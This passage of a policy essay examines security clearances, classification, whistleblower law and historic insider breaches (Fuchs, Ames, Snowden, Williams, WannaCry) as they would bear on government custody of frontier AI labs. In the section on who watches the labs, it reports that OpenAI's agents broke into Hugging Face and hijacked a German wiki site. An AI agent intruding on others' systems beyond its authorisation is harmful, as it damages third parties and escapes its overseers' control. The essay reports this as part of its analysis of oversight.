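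The distinction is sensible, but officials can work around it next time by giving the target an individual review and writing down a reason. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government said in January it would obey the injunction, but left open that agencies might revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons. If an agency found an unpaid tax bill, Ali's reasoning would help Zaid much less. The order also protects only Zaid, although the memorandum had targeted 14 other people, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

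The government appealed both sets of cases to the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 it said it would drop the law-firm appeals, then changed its mind. The court heard arguments on 14 May. *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that Abhishek Kambli of the Justice Department told the judges that a president's decision to take away clearances "is not reviewable", even if he took them from every Catholic or every Asian American. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the government's position would also cover someone who lost a clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe.

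Kambli relied on *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision in which the same court refused to review the loss of a clearance. Clement replied that *Lee* concerned an individual, while these orders covered every lawyer at a firm. One Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual check and lost it that spring, as did colleagues who were about to serve as military reserve officers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Zaid, argues that Congress can limit the president's power over clearances and that *Egan* doesn't bar courts from hearing constitutional claims.

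The government's position has some merit. In its brief in Zaid's case, it argues that the Constitution leaves access to national security secrets to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). A judge who restores a clearance by mistake may expose secrets that no later ruling can recover. But if no court can ever ask why a clearance was taken away, only the president's own restraint prevents revocations made for improper reasons. In June, the Knight Institute still listed Zaid's appeal as awaiting a decision, and in late July the Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing.

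### If every frontier lab required clearances

Revoking a clearance would barely affect most lab researchers now, because their work doesn't depend on one. That would change if every frontier lab had to clear all of its technical staff. Ruth, the researcher with the Canadian husband, might then tell a reporter, without revealing any secrets, that a model the White House wants to deploy is not safe. An agency could suspend her clearance, saying it needs to look again at her foreign relatives, and the lab would have to lock her account the same day.

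No competitor could hire her during the suspension, since they all have the same rule. If the review took as long as the average Top Secret case, she would be out for eight months. Her colleagues would have learned that talking to reporters can lead to suspension. She could still teach or work on smaller models, much as Oppenheimer could still run his institute, so her income might be safe. But she would have no further influence on the systems she was worried about.

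The effect on companies would be greater still. The order against SentinelOne was only a nuisance because the company had fewer than ten cleared employees. The same order against a lab with an entirely cleared workforce would stop its research within a day. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to rely on supply chain statutes, so two courts examined its reasons, though they disagreed about them. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Under the Justice Department's theory, no court could have examined the motive if the Pentagon had suspended clearances instead.

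The power to revoke clearances could be useful against a lab's chief executive, who would need one too. The board might be too weak to remove a chief executive who planned to misuse the lab's systems, and an official who could revoke the clearance would be a real check. But the official could just as easily use this power against a chief executive who refused to let the government misuse the systems, or against engineers whose refusal might stop either the chief executive or the official. Clearances make staff easier to control, and whether that reduces the danger from insiders depends on who has the control.

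Defenders of clearances can fairly reply that these cases are rare. Agencies revoke most clearances for ordinary reasons such as debts, drug use or lies on the questionnaire, and money problems are the most common issue in the published appeals by contractors. Trump's orders and lists singled out about 100 people in 2025, out of the millions eligible for access. Most were prominent former officials, and few resembled an engineer at a lab. Contractors' employees can normally appeal, and judges have blocked the most blatant orders. A government that wants to hurt a lab also has other ways to do it.

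The average clearance holder has little to fear, because most never say anything in public that a president would notice. Researchers at frontier labs quite often do, and on a subject that presidents now care about. Nguyen and Allen also show that the power can reach lower-ranking people. Courts have protected people best where the president announced his motive in writing and the targets were lawyers who knew how to sue, and even then Zaid waited nine months for his injunction. An agency that kept its motive to itself, as Strauss's commission did, would be much harder to stop.

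### Safeguards that Congress would have to write

Most of the current procedure comes from executive orders, which presidents can change, so any protection meant to restrain a president has to be in a statute. The simplest protection is to require fewer people to hold clearances. If only those who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards needed a clearance, a researcher like Ruth could lose hers and still work at the lab.

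The statute would have to forbid revoking a clearance for dissent. Dissent should include public criticism that reveals no secrets, refusal of an order that the employee reasonably believes to be illegal, and the reports to inspectors general that the 2014 law already protects. The statute should also state explicitly that it applies to orders from the president. When a revocation follows soon after dissent, the government should have to show that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, because a careful official will always cite another reason. Ward Evans's point about Oppenheimer suggests a useful test. If officials knew about a debt or a foreign cousin when they granted the clearance, they should have to explain what has changed.

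Group suspensions like SentinelOne's should be illegal. Each suspended person should get written reasons and a lawyer who is cleared to see the evidence, which Oppenheimer's lawyers were not. Agencies would still need to suspend people immediately in an emergency, but the suspension should be paid and should end after, say, 60 days unless an independent tribunal extends it. The person should then be able to appeal to a federal court. Some spies would use these rights to stay on the payroll a little longer, but they would not keep their access.

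*Egan* seems to allow all this, but the government would probably argue that the Constitution gives the president control over clearances whatever Congress says, and nobody can be sure how the Supreme Court would rule. Because model weights are mostly unclassified, Congress could avoid much of the problem by creating a separate authorisation, instead of a clearance, for people who handle them. It has done this for workers at nuclear reactors, where the operator must offer a review to those it turns away. A president's claim to inherent authority over state secrets would have little bearing on such a permit. Labs would still want some cleared staff to read the government's intelligence about foreign spies, but a researcher who lost that access could keep working on the models.

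## Classification and its effect on public oversight

Staff who talk about a lab's unclassified work risk their jobs, but if officials classified the work, staff could go to prison for talking about it. Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive secrecy, nevertheless thinks this is justified for the riskiest systems. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, he calls for the government to treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He argues that publishing safety results does nothing to keep a foreign intelligence service out of a lab.

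### How information becomes secret

Information becomes classified when an official authorized to classify it decides that disclosing it could damage national security, and can identify the damage. Most classification after that copies an earlier decision. An analyst who puts a secret paragraph into a new report has to mark it secret there too, without deciding again whether disclosure could do harm.

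The executive order that governs most classification forbids officials to classify something in order to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. But the officials who apply this rule are often the ones who would be embarrassed, and outsiders can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Officials also have little reason to classify less, because releasing a real secret can end a career and classifying too much almost never does.

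Compartments further reduce the number of people who can see the information, because officials have to admit, or "read in", each person individually. The Pentagon can waive normal reporting to Congress for its most sensitive programmes and brief only the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of four defence committees.

### Could officials classify a private lab's research?

The executive order on classification covers a lab's private research only if the government owns or controls it. Officials can classify the results of research that a lab does under a classified contract. Government custody of a lab's weights would probably count as control too, so a president who took custody might be able to classify the models without a new statute.

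The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception, since it applies to private work too. Its approach comes from the Manhattan Project, where all atomic information was "born classified". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, notes that officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until near the end of the war, when they considered releasing some of the information. Congress adopted the approach in 1946 and kept it when rewriting the act in 1954. The doctrine covers how to produce fuel for nuclear weapons as well as how to design them.

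Officials have occasionally applied the doctrine to private work. They classified SILEX, an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's head of classification remembered at least one other case, which led Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, to correct its claim that SILEX was unique.

*AI "Born Secret"?*, published on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, examines how the Atomic Energy Act applies to AI systems that might work out how to build a nuclear weapon. Read literally, the act would make a model's correct answer secret even if all its training data were public, and the company might not know which answers were secret unless officials told it. But the act's "born secret" doctrine covers only nuclear information. Officials couldn't use it to classify a cheaper way of training models, or a model that is dangerous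 because it is good at hacking.

The doctrine's main court test was *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article, the government sued, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He reasoned that wrongly restricting free speech would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that might help cause a nuclear war.

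The lawsuit gave information away, because the government was unlikely to fight so hard over a design that was wrong. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later wrote a book about the case (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, *Born Secret*, 1981), warned Senator John Glenn that the government's own court filings had helped confirm Morland's design. The Energy Department classified their letter. In September a Madison newspaper printed another letter with much of the same information, and the government gave up. The appeals court dismissed the case as moot, so no higher court has decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

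Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. Several thousand such orders are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device, and the government withdrew the order within about two months, after he and his university protested. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined these orders, public research on cryptography, and the born-secret rule. The act would cover little of the labs' most valuable work, because a company that wants to keep a training method from competitors usually doesn't patent it.

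Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they also call this a "classic prior restraint". A prior restraint bars people from publishing something rather than punishing them afterwards, and American courts are very reluctant to allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If they are right, the government could restrict the weights, which a thief would copy, much more easily than the algorithms, which researchers carry in their heads.

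This objection is much weaker for people who have signed a secrecy agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits of a book he had published without the agency's approval, even though the government conceded that the book revealed no secrets. Officials who wanted to silence lab staff could therefore require such agreements as a condition of contracts and access, and might never need a born-secret law.

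### Who watches the labs now

Several outside groups have partial knowledge of what happens inside frontier labs. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access. OpenAI also reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

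| Who watches | What they can learn now | What they could learn about classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | How models behave, plus any internal records the lab shares | The same if officials clear them, but they could publish only what officials approve |
| Independent researchers | How released models behave, and what AI agents do on other people's computers | The same, but nothing about models that stay inside |
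| Journalists | Whatever staff and documents tell them | Much less, because their sources would risk prison |
| Courts | Internal records that one side in a lawsuit demands | A judge might read them privately, but the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out of the case |
| State regulators | Records they obtain by subpoena | Probably only the unclassified records |
| Shareholders | Finances and the risks a company must disclose | Finances, with classified matters left out |
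| Departing staff (as sources for everyone else) | What they saw, within the limits of trade secret law and their contracts | Only what government reviewers let them say, for life |

Losing departing staff as a source would probably matter most, because journalists, courts and regulators often learn from them what to ask about. The five people who told Reuters about years of security warnings at OpenAI were describing weaknesses that officials could easily have classified. Independent researchers would lose the least, because an AI agent that breaks into someone else's server leaves evidence there, regardless of what the agent's owner has classified.

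### The official substitutes

Because secrecy shuts out the public, governments admit a few overseers. In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees can question agencies, read classified documents and control budgets. Together they include around 40 of the 535 members of Congress. Committee members can't discuss what they learn with voters or most colleagues, and they have few staff with the technical knowledge to challenge what an agency tells them.

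Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they can read files and interview employees. They can publish their findings after officials remove classified information, though a president can dismiss them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges who approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists inside the country. It usually hears only from the government, and a person whose phone the government taps normally never finds out.

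A 1998 law gives intelligence officers and contractors a protected channel for reporting urgent concerns to Congress. They take the concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told the committees it existed.

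### The surveillance programme of 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without the court order normally required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The NSA needed reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. Bush also authorised other activities that remained secret for much longer, and he renewed the whole programme about every 45 days.

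The Offices of the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes who knew about the programme. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room and told them what President Bush had authorised. Bush personally decided whether anyone who would not be running the programme, including lawyers, could be given access. From October 2001 to May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access. They were John Ashcroft, the attorney general; James Baker, who handled intelligence policy; and John Yoo, a lawyer in the office that advises the executive branch on what is legal.

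Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo did not write the first legal opinion directly supporting the programme until November. Colleagues normally review such opinions closely, but nobody else in Yoo's office, including his boss, Jay Bybee, was allowed to know what this one was about. Bybee later learned of Yoo's role from the news.

Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly tried to limit warrantless surveillance for national security and that it couldn't restrict the president's power anyway. He left out a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. He also left out *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, which is the leading precedent on presidential power. He described some of the secret activities inaccurately,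 so his opinions didn't cover what the NSA was actually doing.

The programme's other overseers also had limited access. Until January 2006, the only surveillance court judge with access was the presiding judge, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. The first congressional briefing included only the four leaders of the two intelligence committees. No Justice Department prosecutor responsible for terrorism cases had access until mid-2004, so the lawyers best placed to judge whether the department owed defendants evidence from the programme could not do so.

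The review improved as soon as more lawyers could take part. After Yoo left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin took over his role and persuaded the White House to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of Yoo's old office. The two men found the problems within months. By early March 2004, Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, agreed with them. Then Ashcroft fell seriously ill, which left Comey in charge.

On 10 March 2004 the White House briefed eight congressional leaders on its dispute with the Justice Department over the legality of the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, but invited nobody from the department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said the leaders agreed that the programme should continue, which three of them later denied. That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to the hospital room of the attorney general, John Ashcroft, to get his signature. Ashcroft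 refused and pointed out that his deputy, James Comey, was now acting attorney general. The next day President Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's certification instead.

Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, all drafted resignation letters. Comey and Mueller each took their concerns to Bush on 12 March. Five days later he decided to change some activities and stop others that the department considered legally unsupported. Checks inside the executive branch succeeded, but this took more than two years and depended on several senior officials being willing to resign.

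The administration reasonably feared that a leak would warn terrorists, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers would hardly have raised that risk, since scores of NSA staff already knew. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse by its employees, who had training, supervision and limits on whom they could target. Those controls could catch an employee who exceeded the president's order, but they gave no protection if the order itself was unlawful.

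The public learned of one part of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005, and Congress openly debated it only after that. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged, so the secrecy had not been necessary to get that power. The inspectors general reported in July 2009, after Ashcroft and Yoo, among others, had declined or not answered requests for interviews. The Justice Department's inspector general announced the release of a fuller version in 2015, after the *Times* had sued for it.

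### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The agency wouldn't send the documents to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them at a CIA facility in Virginia, on computers the agency provided. The CIA agreed to stay out of the staff's part of the network.

In January 2014, CIA employees searched the Senate staff's part of the network anyway, to find out how the staff had obtained a critical internal review. John Brennan, then CIA director, publicly denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, including two lawyers, had improperly gained access. He also found no factual basis for the agency's suggestion to the Justice Department that Senate staff might have committed a crime. Brennan apologised,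 but a review board he had set up recommended no punishment, and prosecutors charged nobody.

The committee still published a summary of its findings that December, and the inspector general did his job. But the committee would have been much safer with its own computers. That would be hard to arrange for a classified AI system, because overseers would have to test the model where its custodian kept it and rely on the custodian's logs. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures already often lack access and capacity in these areas. It suggests that Congress require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records.

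### Findings that are dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

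That was probably the right decision. If the labs had published the methods, criminals and foreign agencies could have used them while banks, hospitals and ordinary users still relied on the weak systems. The labs also told people to move faster to newer standards that the findings don't affect. The secrecy should become less important as people switch. Ordinary classification has no such natural end and can easily last 25 years.

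Even well-justified secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge what officials tell them. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that the encryption flaws found by AI models posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA in its own statement called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but nobody outside government could check. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

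The findings also create an insider problem, because anyone at the labs or in government who knows the methods could misuse them, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Limiting access is sensible, but some independent experts should have it, because the labs and the government both have reasons to control how the discovery is presented.

The labs' announcement also gives a reason not to rely on secrecy for long: American labs "are not the only research labs". A rival with a strong enough model may find the same weaknesses, and may also rediscover many training methods. Classification would be most useful for the weights, which a rival can't work out independently, and least useful for safety test results, which the public has the most reason to see.

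### OpenAI's dismissals and the whistleblower bills

Companies keep secrets even without government classification. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

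The researchers disagreed. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked like OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

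Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information the researchers shared concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect from spies. But nobody has published the information, and OpenAI has not explained in detail what was wrong with sharing it. The researchers could at least publish their letter and argue with the company on social media. At a classified project, they would have had to show the letter to government reviewers before publishing it.

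The law probably doesn't protect employees who take concerns to outside safety groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explained that California protects employees who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be legally protected. That is reasonable for disclosures of model weights and code, but too strict for a researcher who tells an evaluator that a test result is wrong, particularly when the company invited the evaluator in.

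California's AI safety law, SB 53, has given some lab staff whistleblower protections since January 2026. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee would therefore have to judge how large a disaster a fault might cause before reporting it.

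Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold by covering reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill was still before Congress on 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the armed services committees. A separate Senate bill on whistleblowers who work for government contractors was on the House's list for 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

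Grassley's approach would help an employee warn the government about a company. It would help less if the government ran the lab, because the warning might go to the same officials it was about. Forethought's proposal to let national security whistleblowers talk to Congress would therefore matter more at a classified lab than Grassley's lower threshold.

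## Insider breaches at agencies that already hold sensitive capabilities

If the American government took custody of frontier AI, it would probably give the job to an agency such as the NSA or the CIA, or to a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos. All three already work under a state security regime, and insiders have still stolen from each. Some took documents, and others took working hacking tools, the closest thing on record to stolen model weights.

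| Insider | Position | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos | About 8 years | Codebreakers read old Soviet telegrams |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | More than 5 years | The same telegrams |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA counterintelligence officer | Nearly 9 years | Investigators matched his bank deposits to his meetings with Soviet officials |
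| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent | About 21 years, with breaks | The FBI bought his file from a Russian source |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor | About 10 months | Newspapers published the documents |
| Harold Martin | NSA contractor | About 20 years | A security company reportedly passed on odd messages from his Twitter account |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer | About 11 months | WikiLeaks published the files |
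| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard technician | More than a year | The documents spread online |
| Peter Williams | Executive at a defence contractor | About 2½ years | A foreign broker was offering the company's software |

Routine vetting caught none of the nine. The list is skewed, though, since cases become famous partly because nobody stopped them early. Few people have heard of Jareh Dalke. He worked at the NSA for less than four weeks in the summer of 2022 and then tried to send secrets to Russia through someone he thought was a Russian agent but who worked for the FBI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*.

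### Two spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, was already passing British nuclear research to the Soviet Union when he came to the United States with a British scientific mission in late 1943. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method of compressing plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion, so his normal work gave him access to the most valuable secrets. He wrote a detailed description of the bomb and gave it to a Soviet courier.

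The vetting of Klaus Fuchs failed before he arrived at the Manhattan Project. MI5, the British security service, had received a report in the 1930s that he was a communist and had given it little weight. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, accepted Britain's word that it had checked its own scientists.

Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. In the autumn of 1944, on leave in New York, he offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. He and Fuchs didn't know about each other, so Soviet scientists could check one man's account against the other's.

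Groves wanted strict compartments, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss one another's problems, because the bomb would otherwise take longer. Stricter compartments would have narrowed what the two spies learned, but both would still have known about implosion because they worked on it.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history. He served nine years in a British prison. Prosecutors never charged Hall, because they would have had to reveal that the United States was reading Soviet telegrams. He moved to England and became a biophysicist, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

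### Insiders who worked in security

Aldrich Ames ran the CIA branch that protected the agency's Soviet operations from spies. In 1985 he began selling the names of its Soviet sources to the KGB, and at least ten people were executed as a result. He passed two polygraph tests and, on a government salary, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the CIA for tolerating his years of misconduct, including heavy drinking.

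While Robert Hanssen was spying for the Soviet Union, his superiors at the FBI asked him to help look for a Soviet spy in the bureau. The FBI later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, and it identified Hanssen only after paying about $7 million for material from the KGB's files. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2003 that Hanssen had avoided detection mainly because the bureau's internal security was weak, not because he was a brilliant spy.

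Peter Williams is the closest match to a frontier lab executive. He was a senior manager at Trenchant, the arm of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the American government and a few allies. Many such tools exploit a "zero-day", a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Williams had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, so an intelligence agency had already trusted him with this kind of work.

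Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) uses court records to reconstruct what Williams did. In April 2022 he contacted a Russian broker under the name John Taylor. Over the next three years he sold the broker at least eight tools or parts of tools, under contracts that promised him more than $4 million. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams copied it onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney.

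In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software. The company opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the investigator. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. Trenchant also dismissed another employee. Colleagues said the company suspected the employee of stealing tools, which the employee denies. Zetter Zero Day raises the possibility that Williams steered the blame towards this employee, but the records don't prove it.

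Williams kept selling while the FBI investigated. In July 2025 he told agents that the most likely way to steal the code was to download it onto a portable device, the method he had used. They confronted him with the evidence in August, and he confessed.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million and says he admitted harming American and Australian intelligence. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that L3Harris had probably built a set of iPhone hacking tools that Russian spies and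 Chinese criminals later used. Nobody has shown that those tools came from Williams.

Either side of the custody debate can use this case. Trenchant is a private company, and a government laboratory might have searched people for hard drives at the door. But Trenchant worked only for governments, kept its code offline and had hired its manager from the intelligence world, so it already had much of what advocates of a state security regime want for AI labs. It lacked an investigator who didn't answer to the thief. A lab could fill this gap without the state's help by having its board or an outside firm run any inquiry that might reach an executive.

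Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the insider threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. In March 2025 he emailed what he thought was a friendly foreign government and offered it secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, someone tipped off the FBI, and an undercover agent replied to him. Cameras near his desk then recorded him copying classified information by hand and apparently hiding the pages in his socks (Government Executive, 2025). An insider couldn't steal a model's weights this way, but might be able to write down the idea behind a training method on a single page.

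Agents arrested Laatsch in May 2025, about two months after his first email. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* gives 27 January 2027 as his sentencing date. The FBI caught him quickly because he wrote to a stranger. His division's monitoring might not have detected him, since he knew how such monitoring worked.

### Administrators who could copy almost everything

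Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Joshua Schulte all had technical jobs with broad access to computer systems. Snowden administered NSA systems in Hawaii for two contractors in 2012 and 2013. He could browse large collections of files with little supervision and copy them to portable drives. The House Intelligence Committee later said that he had taken more than 1.5 million documents and caused "tremendous damage", although most of the evidence for the damage claim is still secret. By the time newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013, he was in Hong Kong.

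The NSA promised to tighten its controls, partly by requiring two people for some sensitive tasks. In August 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency still hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, or fully introduced the technology to monitor them. That same month, FBI agents searched Harold Martin's home in Maryland and found stacks of classified papers and about 50 terabytes of data in the house, a shed and his car. Fifty terabytes could hold 25 copies of a model with a trillion weights. Martin had kept his clearance while working for a series of contractors. Prosecutors never showed that he had given anything to anyone, and a judge sentenced him to nine years.

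The CIA breach is the closest parallel to the theft of a dangerous AI model. Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence. He fell out with a colleague and with managers, and prosecutors said he secretly restored administrator access that managers had revoked. In the spring of 2016 he copied the tools and documentation, which he later sent to WikiLeaks. A jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 he received a 40-year sentence, which also covered his possession of child sexual abuse images.

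The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which does not name Schulte, calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force estimated that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and couldn't be more precise because nobody had monitored what users did on the network. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on portable drives, and most of the sensitive cyber weapons weren't compartmented. Even so, the network had passed its official security certification and met every agency requirement at the time.

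The CIA also missed warning signs about people with access, partly because its medical, personnel and security offices didn't share what they knew. IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems* reports that the agency had to shut down some intelligence operations after the publication. The task force's findings became public only because prosecutors used part of them in court and Sen. Ron Wyden then obtained the document, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

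According to the task force, security was lax because the CIA unit put building weapons ahead of protecting them "in a press to meet growing and critical mission needs". The unit did this even though it had no shareholders or commercial rivals. A government AI project that believed it was racing China would face the same pressure, so custody may not fix the incentives of a lab in a race.

The unit's protections may have worked for the finished versions of its tools, which were kept separately in the Gold folder. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have this folder. It was better protected, and at several terabytes it was hard to copy out. This is some evidence for the proposals to limit how fast anyone can move data out of a lab. A private company can set such limits as easily as the CIA can.

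### From an NSA tool to the WannaCry attack

The best-documented harm from a lost government hacking tool came from the NSA:

1. The NSA found a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and wrote a tool, known as EternalBlue, to break in through it. The agency reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.
2. In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools and offering others for sale.
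3. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.
4. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online for anyone to download.
5. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and led hospitals in England to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The following month, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack that began in Ukraine and did around $10 billion of damage worldwide.

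Nobody has publicly proved where the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators looked at Martin. Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, admitted taking classified material home, but prosecutors charged neither man with supplying the group. Foreign hackers may have broken into a computer that the NSA was using, or an NSA operator may have left the tools on one by mistake. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of some of the tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The Chinese group may have captured them during an NSA attack.

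WannaCry can't count as a proven insider breach, but it does show how little control the custodian has once a copy is out. Within four weeks of EternalBlue's publication, a hostile government had built it into a weapon that hit hospitals in an allied country. A fix already existed, and the damage would have been much smaller if everyone had installed it. A stolen AI model could be worse in this respect, because it can look for new flaws when people fix the old ones.

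### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

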